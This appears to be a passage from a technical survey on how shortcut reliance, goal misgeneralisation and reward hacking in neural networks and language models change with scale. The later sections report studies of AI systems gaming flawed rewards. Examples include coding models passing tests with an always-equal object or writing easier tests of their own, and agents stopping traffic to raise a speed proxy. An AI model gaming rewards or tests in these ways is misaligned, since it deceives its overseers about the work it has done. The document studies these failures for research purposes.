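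In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ran nine of the eleven tasks on three reasoning models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini). All three stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were close to perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra.

The contest's inverse trends were therefore poor forecasts for several tasks, even though they had held across families from several laboratories. The recovery can't be credited to size alone, because GPT-4 and the reasoning models differ from their predecessors in training data, fine-tuning and the use of written reasoning, and their developers have not published their sizes. A trend fitted to one family may not hold for successors built differently.

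### Resisting a user who is wrong

Reversals with size also occur in newer families. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 770 claims from US government climate assessments. The models had to identify the experts' confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. In some versions of the prompt, a user pushed for a wrong answer at the far end of the scale, for instance by mentioning researchers who considered the evidence weak.

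When the prompt contained this appeal to authority but no supporting evidence, accuracy in Google's Gemma-3 family was 54.2% at 270 million parameters, 0% at 1 billion and 4 billion, and 26.9% at 12 billion. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, it was 0% at 0.5 billion, 7.4% at 7 billion and 36% at 32 billion. When the prompt included all of the experts' supporting text, accuracy under pressure was higher for many models but still did not rise steadily with size in either family.

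The smallest Gemma model probably isn't robust, even though it looks like the most robust of its family. It also scored 54.2% without any pressure, and the experts had rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a model that answered "high" almost every time would get nearly the same score whatever the user wrote. On this reading, the family follows the same sequence as in the distractor account: the 270-million-parameter model was too weak to respond to the user, the middle models gave in, and the 12-billion-parameter model resisted some of the time.

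A developer can check for this by comparing each small model with a trivial rule, such as always choosing the most common answer. If a model does no better than the rule, its score is weak evidence of how well it resists the cue, and including it in the fit could reverse the apparent trend.

Accuracy also depended on how much evidence the prompt included. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy fell from 26.9% to 16.6% when the prompt included a description of the evidence, and to 11.7% when it also described gaps in the research. Adding the experts' explanation of their confidence raised it to 47.3%. Mistral-7B, from another family, rose from 4.3% to 38.1% with the description of the evidence alone. Curves of accuracy against model size could therefore look quite different depending on the context in the prompt.

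The benefit of size also depends on the kind of misleading input. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 recent models partly solved school maths problems with a flaw in the working, and divided each model's accuracy on these by its accuracy when the working was correct. For each tenfold increase in size, this ratio rose by 0.194 for arithmetic errors, 0.026 for false claims attributed to the problem's author, and 0.006 for irrelevant extra steps.

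Some of this difference is a ceiling effect. Most small models were already close to a ratio of 1 on false claims and extra steps, so larger ones had little room to improve. The slopes are also rough, because they pool models from different families and use guesses for the sizes of the closed models. Within Mistral's range, though, larger models lost less accuracy to arithmetic errors. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% in the 3-billion-parameter model, from 98% to 69% in the 8-billion one and from 97% to 89% in the largest.

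### Growing a model and lengthening its reasoning

Developers can also spend more compute on a finished model by letting it write out more reasoning before it answers. The results of Gema and colleagues suggest that this does not have the same effect on shortcuts as training a larger model, so a small model that reasons for longer probably can't stand in for a large one.

On the nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, longer reasoning mostly raised accuracy or left it unchanged. On Memo Trap, however, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The researchers had to build new tasks to find ones on which longer reasoning hurts accuracy.

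In one of these, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. Its written reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

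Another task, closer to the usual idea of a shortcut, was to predict students' grades from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. With solved examples in the prompt, its predictions stayed closely tied to study time however long it reasoned. The examples in the Inverse Scaling Prize's Hindsight Neglect task had supplied the misleading cue, but these helped to correct one, presumably because they were a random sample of students rather than chosen to fit a wrong rule.

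The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In one, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the other, they sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With five distracting statements in the prompt, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 model on the fruit questions fell from 70% to 30% as the sampled answers got longer, but it showed no such decline when the researchers asked for more reasoning. The first method gives better evidence of cause. A model that has already made a mistake may write more as a result, so the longer sampled answers could be wrong for reasons other than their length.

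A forecast for a reasoning model therefore needs to specify how long the model will reason, and the smaller models need to be tested at comparable lengths. On the fruit questions, nearly all the models were close to perfect with little or no reasoning. A plot of accuracy against size at that setting would be flat and near 100%, and would not show the errors that some of the same models make when they reason for longer.

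## Repeated training runs and sudden changes with size

Most of the language-model curves in the last section had one training run at each size. Two points on such a curve differ partly because of size and partly because of the seed, and one run per size isn't enough to separate the two effects. This matters little for ID accuracy, which is usually similar across repeated runs, but shortcut reliance can differ enormously between them.

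### One recipe, a hundred models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a standard dataset for judging whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs shared their pretrained weights and training data, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On new MNLI sentence pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

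The researchers then used HANS, a test set with conflict cases for several shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor". On conflict cases for this word-overlap shortcut, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%. HANS has only two possible answers, so every wrong answer on these cases matches the shortcut, and shortcut reliance ranged from 45% to 95%.

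| Type of conflict case | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

All 100 runs failed on passive sentences, so any one of them would have revealed that weakness. Performance on the other types varied so much between runs that a single run could have shown almost any level of performance.

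The standard deviation between runs was 12 points across all the word-overlap conflict cases. If a developer trained one model at each of two sizes, and seeds mattered this much at both, the difference between the two models' scores would have a standard deviation of about 17 points even if size had no effect. Averaging 16 runs at each size would reduce that to about 4 points.

The runs also seem to have found distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found the runs that followed the shortcut in separate basins from those that did relatively well. A basin is a region of weight settings with low training error, separated from other basins by settings with higher error.

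The variation between training runs of a small model may not show how much a larger one varies. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for BERT-base and BERT-large on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Excluding the variation due to the limited number of test examples, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08 points, a tenfold difference. These are in-distribution errors on one small dataset, and BERT-large was known to be unstable in fine-tuning, so the ratio may not carry over to other models.

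### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models that score about equally well on ID data. Some of these models use a shortcut and others don't, and the seed can determine which one a developer gets. If the shortcut were necessary for the best ID score, every successful run would learn it and they would all fail in similar ways.

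They use an epidemic forecast to illustrate the problem. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.4 per day with β = 0.5 and *D* = 10, and also with β = 0.9 and *D* = 2. The early data fit both pairs equally well, but under the standard equations about 48% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 12% in the second.

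Their experiments with image classifiers show that the random seed can matter less in a larger model on some tests and more on others. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks from scratch and fine-tuned a much larger network, BiT, 30 times from one pretrained checkpoint. ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across runs of either model. On heavily pixelated pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for BiT, but on pictures with altered contrast it was 0.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.9 for BiT. BiT's figures exclude any variation from pretraining, since its runs shared a checkpoint.

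The pretraining seed can considerably affect how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version of BERT with five seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times. In one task, the models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and could use the usual gender of a profession as a shortcut. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation between the models' gender associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar results. Accuracy barely helped identify the models with weaker gender associations, since its rank correlation with the strength of those associations was only 0.08.

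A developer who repeats only the fine-tuning step to save compute would therefore miss some of the variation. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result on such a test applies to one checkpoint, and that comparing architectures or learning algorithms requires several seeds. Differences between seeds don't explain every irregular plot, though, since averaging over ten seeds barely reduced the scatter on Camelyon17.

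### Smooth curves and jumps from the same recipe

Variation between runs can also make a gradual change look sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each of many sizes on two tasks:

- **Addition.** The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote the answers backwards, with hints marking the position of each digit. There were 200 seeds per size.
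- **Counting.** Given two numbers, the models had to write out every number from the first to the second. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. There were 250 seeds per size.

An answer counted as correct only if all of it was right. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with low accuracy on the longer problems and one with high accuracy.

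The researchers then drew scaling curves the usual way, with one run per size and the same seed at every size. Some seeds gave a nearly straight rise and others a sudden jump. The starting weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another, so reusing a seed does not make the runs comparable, and each curve is in effect a series of separate draws. The curve jumps when one draw comes from the low cluster and the next from the high cluster, and it looks smooth when successive draws come from a single cluster that shifts gradually.

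The share of addition runs that exceeded 20% accuracy rose gradually with model size, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common accuracy jumped, because at some size the high-accuracy cluster came to contain more runs than the low-accuracy one.

The high cluster did appear abruptly, once the addition models had three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, two attention heads per layer. On the counting task, one-layer models of every width failed on the longer sequences, although all were nearly perfect on sequences of the trained length. It therefore seems that a model below some minimum size cannot learn the general method, and that above this size the chance of learning it rises gradually. Most runs still failed at the sizes where success first became possible, so a developer with one run per size would probably have placed the minimum too high.

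Clusters can even produce a U-shaped curve. If a share *p* of runs succeed,

average accuracy = *p* · (average of successful runs) + (1 − *p*) · (average of failed runs)

Suppose failed runs score 5%. If *p*, the share of runs that succeed, falls from 60% to 40% while successful runs improve from 80% to 90%, average accuracy falls from 50% to 39%. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models, average accuracy fell and then recovered, while the average among successful runs kept rising.

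### Larger models that split between a rule and a shortcut

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models learned an intended rule or a shortcut. The models had to turn statements into questions, for example changing "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The intended rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the shortcut moves the first auxiliary verb. All the training questions fitted both rules. The test used statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the shortcut gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

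The researchers also trained the models to copy sentences, and varied the share of these sentences whose structure favours the intended rule. When the share was 90%, three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on the test, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Each larger model therefore tended to answer more consistently, although scores differed more between models. Even when all the copied sentences favoured the intended rule, some models learned the shortcut.

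A forecast of average accuracy would be a poor guide here because almost no six-layer model scored near it. A developer would need to know the chance that the large run learns the shortcut.

The researchers also tested language models by randomising the last attention layer and output layer of two Qwen2.5 models and continuing to train them, with 80 seeds per setting. When 10% of the training text came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model formed two clusters. One scored near 0% because it failed to answer in the right format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or more. This is weaker evidence about large models, because most of each network kept its original weights and the two clusters differed mainly in whether they answered in the right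 format.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose one run in ten learns the intended rule at a given size. The chance that five runs all miss it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a developer who trained five models would more likely than not conclude that the size was too small. The developer would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success.

Five successes are not very reassuring either. If 45% of runs learned the shortcut, five runs would still all avoid it about 5% of the time.

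Single runs at several sizes can also hide a steady improvement. Suppose the chance of learning the intended rule rises over four sizes, from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90%, and a developer trains one model at each. The developer has a 71% chance of seeing failures followed only by successes, which would look like a sudden jump. The jump would most often appear at the third size (34%), but it could also appear at the fourth (23%) or the second (15%). In about a quarter of cases, a success at one size would be followed by a failure at the next, which would look like inverse scaling.

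Small models take little enough compute that a developer can train them many times and estimate these chances. The large model will usually be trained only once, so even an accurate forecast of a 90% chance of avoiding the shortcut leaves a 10% chance that the model relies on it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Zhao and colleagues were responding to an older argument about whether sudden jumps are real. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

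Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's performance stayed flat as model size increased and was no better than chance at the largest size. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be responsible. PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later did better than chance with roughly eight times the training compute of the largest GPT-3, so more scale was enough without a major change in design.

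Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that strict scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters *N*:

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), with α below zero

If an answer has *L* tokens and counts only when all of them are right, accuracy is about *p^L*, assuming that errors are independent. For a five-token answer, the two ways of scoring give:

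| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Counting wrong tokens can show progress in the weakest models that strict scoring misses. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic in a similar way, its performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under strict scoring. The researchers also found that two strict measures accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests.

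Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability of the right answer rose with size among small models, even though their accuracy stayed flat. But they noted that this improvement did not let them predict when accuracy would rise, and that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers could not explain jumps on classification tasks.

Some sudden changes still appear under continuous scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, pretrained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing, until pretraining loss fell below about 2.2, and then it rose. The probability given to the correct option, a continuous score, followed the same pattern. Models with the same loss performed alike regardless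 of size, so a small model trained for longer could also reach the threshold if its loss could fall that far. The 2.2 threshold applies to their data and tokens. The curve bends rather than jumping vertically, but a line fitted before the bend would have predicted no progress.

Zhao and colleagues similarly checked their clusters. When they replaced exact scoring on addition with the loss on each answer's worst token, the runs still formed two groups. On MMLU and question formation, a statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that the losses formed a single cluster. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a further counterexample, a retrieval task that transformers need a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty.

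*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The way abilities are scored explains many of the sudden jumps, but changing the score won't remove any minimum model size an ability requires or any split in results between repeated training runs.

### How a smooth preference can flip an answer

Strict scoring is hard to avoid with shortcuts because the answer the model gives is usually what matters. For each conflict case, let *d* be the log-probability of the intended answer minus that of the shortcut answer. A model that always gives the more probable of these two answers switches to the intended one when *d* rises above zero, even if *d* has been rising slowly.

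If *d* follows a normal distribution across the conflict set, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

shortcut reliance = Φ(−*m*/*s*)

The table shows four invented models in order of size, with *m* rising by the same amount each time.

| Model | Mean *m* | Reliance if *s* = 0.25 | Reliance if *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 98% | 69% |
| 3 | +0.5 | 2% | 31% |
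| 4 | +1.5 | 0% | 7% |

When the conflict cases are all alike, reliance collapses between the second and third models. A line through the first two models' values of *m* would predict this, but their answers alone would give a developer little reason to expect it. A developer could also miss a coming rise in reliance, since *m* could fall towards zero while reliance still looked negligible. The average lead in Kukreja and colleagues' false-statement test changed sign in this way at the largest Cerebras-GPT model.

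Extrapolating *m* is harder than extrapolating ordinary loss because *m* depends on the probability of a particular wrong answer. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely results on individual test questions track training compute. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When that probability was expressed as a share of the total for the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. A continuous score computed from those shares did not restore the relationship. A forecast of *m* therefore needs its own back-test. If runs split into clusters, the forecast also needs several seeds, since an average *m* near zero could come from a mix of runs that strongly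 favor the shortcut and runs that strongly disfavor it.

### When the intended feature is the rare one

Small models may also miss something because it is too rare in their training data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, begin with a standard formula for loss, in which *D* is now the amount of training data:

loss = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

With unlimited data, the last term vanishes but *A*/*N*^α remains. A small model would therefore never reach the loss of a sufficiently larger one, however long it trained. The researchers treat this only as motivation, because the formula may not hold at such extremes.

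They then analysed a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks and has room for a limited number of features. The best such network keeps the features with the highest *utility*, which is a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and its features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Their utilities are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06, 0.04 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 5% and needs one feature of importance 1, which has a utility of 0.05 and ranks fifth. A network with room for four features leaves it out, even though the network could easily learn the rare task if trained on that task alone. If the rare task made up 15% of the data, its feature would rank third.

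A small network loses the rare feature during training because updates from common tasks overwrite the little it learns from each rare example before the next one appears. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so they produce weaker updates and the rare feature can build up. When the researchers kept the rare task's overall frequency fixed but presented it in widely spaced batches, narrow networks forgot much more between batches than wide ones.

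They tested this in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed two artificial tasks into the text, comparing tokens by a hidden order and a form of addition. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also did well on examples absent from training, so they had not just memorised answers. The experiments did not include language models above 4 billion parameters or small ones trained for an unusually long time, so the claim that small models would never learn such tasks rests on the theory and the simple networks.

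An intended feature can be rare in this sense even when it is present in every training example. If a shortcut gives the right answer in 99% of cases, a model that already uses the shortcut gains from the intended feature mainly in the other 1%. Small models might then rely almost entirely on the shortcut at every size, with no downward trend to extrapolate, while a larger model learns the intended feature. Developers could test for this by making conflict cases more common in the small models' training data. If the model size needed to learn the intended feature falls steadily as conflict cases become more common, developers could use that trend to estimate roughly the size needed at the real frequency.

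The estimate could easily be wrong, because the rare tasks in Huang and colleagues' experiments did not compete with an easy cue for the same answer. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the shortcut suppressed the intended feature. Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks could memorise rare conflict cases and still rely on the shortcut.

Small models may fail to learn a shortcut whose cue appears in only a tiny part of the training data, while a larger model may have the capacity to learn it. None of the small models would then rely on that cue, and the trend fitted to them would be flat at zero.

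## Fine-tuned assistants and reinforcement-learning agents

Most of the models discussed so far gave a single answer, so following a shortcut produced a single wrong answer. Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent to take a series of actions by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. A shortcut can then become a *proxy goal*, a goal that differs from the intended one but whose pursuit earned reward during training. An agent with a proxy goal can still pursue it skilfully in unfamiliar surroundings.

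### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still handled the obstacles well, so its skills had carried over but the intended goal had not, a failure the researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

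They then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the target over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the target's usual location.

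Counting the coins an agent collects can overstate how well it has learned to seek them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the standard agent probably picked up most of its coins in passing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also scores agents on the proxy goal, to check that they are pursuing it and not just playing badly. Comparisons between agents of different sizes need both scores, because a larger agent may collect more coins only because it survives longer.

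### Larger agents and flawed rewards

CoinRun's reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. In *reward hacking*, the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well on it without doing what the designers wanted. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied whether more capable agents do this more. They trained agents on a flawed proxy reward and then measured a true reward that represented the designers' aims.

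They used four simulated environments: motorway traffic, social-distancing policy during a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane. The table lists the nine proxy rewards and what happened as the agents' networks grew.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
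| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
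| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

The researchers varied the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. The researchers call these abrupt changes *phase transitions*.

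The clearest phase transition occurred in the task where a car joins a motorway. Smaller agents merged the car, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped it before the merge and left it there. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were already on the motorway than waiting to join, but it also raised the average commuting time. In the COVID simulation, a larger agent imposed restrictions before any visible signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it was politically damaging, which the proxy reward did not measure.

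In the insulin case, behavior changed gradually as agent size increased. Larger agents gave more insulin and lowered the patient's health risk, but the treatment cost more overall. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the patient, since someone who can afford the insulin might prefer the larger agent's treatment.

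Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. More precise control of the cars lowered the true reward, and more COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered it slightly. They also varied training time in Riverraid, using the reward that gives too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards moved together early in training, but longer training lowered the true reward. Larger networks had not lowered it there, so a forecast based only on network size would have missed the decline.

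### Did the smaller agents give any warning?

Pan and colleagues found little warning before the phase transitions, and concluded that extrapolating visible trends would miss some cases of reward hacking. Comparing the two rewards was not a reliable way to predict it either, because in most cases they were strongly and positively correlated, even where larger agents went on to exploit the difference between them.

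A switch between two plans could explain these jumps, whereas all-or-nothing scoring cannot, because the true reward is continuous. If stopping the car earns even slightly more proxy reward than merging, a capable agent has a reason to stop it every time. Developers could check for such a loophole without training a large agent, by writing a simple program that stops the car and comparing its proxy reward with that of the small agents. If the program scores higher, the loophole exists and the small agents have not found it. This test only works for exploits that someone has thought of.

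The researchers also tried to detect hacking by measuring how much an agent's actions differed from those of a small or medium-sized agent they trusted. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck task but 45.2% on a COVID task, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. This method also requires the larger agent to exist already.

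### Language models trained on flawed rewards

Recent studies have repeated the comparison with families of language models and found different effects of size. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained four sizes of one model to answer safe questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model from the same family then judged which responses were hacks.

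Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a weak AI grader to check medical answers against a list of criteria. They measured how often three stronger models all rejected a criterion that the grader had newly begun to credit.

| Study and reward | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Rate of hacking or undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|
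| Yao and colleagues, favours refusal | 2, 4, 8, 32 | 42.6%, 33.2%, 19.1%, 18.3% |
| Yao and colleagues, adds keywords | 2, 4, 8, 32 | 25.5%, 16.6%, 14.5%, 11.9% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak grader | 7, 14, 32 | Rose during training from about 39% by about 25 points at every size |

One possible explanation is how difficult the exploit is compared with the task. Any model can refuse a question, so small models can exploit the first reward easily, while larger ones are better at answering properly. The weak grader's mistakes may be about as easy for a model with 7 billion parameters to exploit as for one with 32 billion. Testing this would require varying the two difficulties separately within one model family.

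Even a steady decline can be hard to extrapolate. A power law fitted to the three smaller models under Yao and colleagues' first reward would forecast a hacking rate of about 9% at 32 billion parameters, half the measured 18.3%.

The training algorithm also affects how the hacking rate changes with model size. When Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal sentence and penalised everything else, the rate stayed between 48% and 53% across three sizes with GRPO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. A developer who compared the two algorithms only on the smallest model would have expected GRPO to remain clearly safer.

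Grader quality had a larger effect than model size in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. With a stronger grader, the rate of undeserved credit on medical answers stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But a larger grader isn't necessarily a stronger one. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, which score answers during training, and found that one with 20 billion parameters was easier to fool than several smaller ones.

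A remedy that works on small models can also fail on large ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested fine-tuning models on answers selected from their own output. This reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the runs at 70 billion, where hacking rose by 23% on average. By contrast, it suppressed spurious correlations substantially more in the larger models.

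Comparisons between unrelated models are weaker evidence. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed more of the hidden tests, which used the same features in combination. The researchers count the difference between visible and hidden results as reward hacking, although a model that could not make the features work together would produce the same difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, does not infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture.

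### Forecasting when hacking will begin

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used small models to forecast the *onset* of hacking in a larger one, meaning the first training step at which at least half of its sampled answers were hacks. The models solved programming problems, but could also earn full reward by writing their own, easier tests. Models that hacked more often before training did not reliably reach onset earlier, so the researchers built a simulator of the training process.

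For each problem, the simulator keeps the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step it samples answers from these probabilities, works out which ones training would reward, and updates the probabilities. If *x* is the change since the start of training in the log-odds of a behaviour, the basic update is

new *x* = (1 + η*A*) · *x* + η*b*

where η is the learning rate. *A* and *b* depend on the latest batch of answers, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

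The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast the median onset of hacking for eight training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. They took the starting probabilities from the larger model's own answers before reinforcement learning. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5% against five other runs, which shows how much the runs varied. One recipe had zero error with both methods, presumably because hacking never reached half of the answers and every run received the same default value. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error would be 12.9%.

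This is encouraging, but both models trained on the same problems with the same loophole, and the result depended on the smaller model finding it. If only the larger model could find an exploit, the smaller model's runs would contain no hacking to learn from.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier sign. They rewarded a 14-billion-parameter coding model for passing an incomplete set of tests. The model could pass without solving the problem by creating an object that counts as equal to anything, and its hacking rate eventually approached 65%. At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit the tests. Its scores on these questions rose before hacking became common and helped to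 predict later hacking even while the current rate was low. However, the forecast was for later in the same run, not for a larger model.

### Accidental correlations in fine-tuning data

Developers also train assistants on demonstrations, which are example requests with suitable responses. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, showed that these demonstrations can teach unintended shortcuts. They studied Tülu 3, a family of assistants with public training data. In about 250 of the examples, the response corrected a question with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject questions in that form, even some with true premises, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or adding questions with true premises, made the false denials less common.

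The Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share their fine-tuning data, so the researchers could compare how strongly each had learned the same accidental correlations. They added a trigger to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the associated behaviour appeared. They tested three triggers:

- Asking in Malay or Indonesian led to shorter answers.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" led to code without an introduction.
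- A character's backstory in a maths problem led to a particular format for the solution.

All three models had learned these correlations. The smallest was the most consistently affected, but there was no obvious trend with size.

This flat result is good evidence that a 50-fold increase in size did not remove the correlations, but much weaker evidence that size makes no difference. Suppose the correlations' true effect fell by 5 points from each model to the next larger one, and chance differences between training runs had a standard deviation of 10 points, slightly less than in McCoy and colleagues' BERT experiment. The three measurements would decrease with each increase in size only about 34% of the time, compared with 17% if size made no difference. A developer could reasonably expect a larger model trained on the same data to learn a correlation that the smaller ones had learned, but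 could not predict how strongly.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the correlations and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. Murray and colleagues found no simple way to predict which correlations would strengthen or weaken.

### Could enough scale cure causal confusion?

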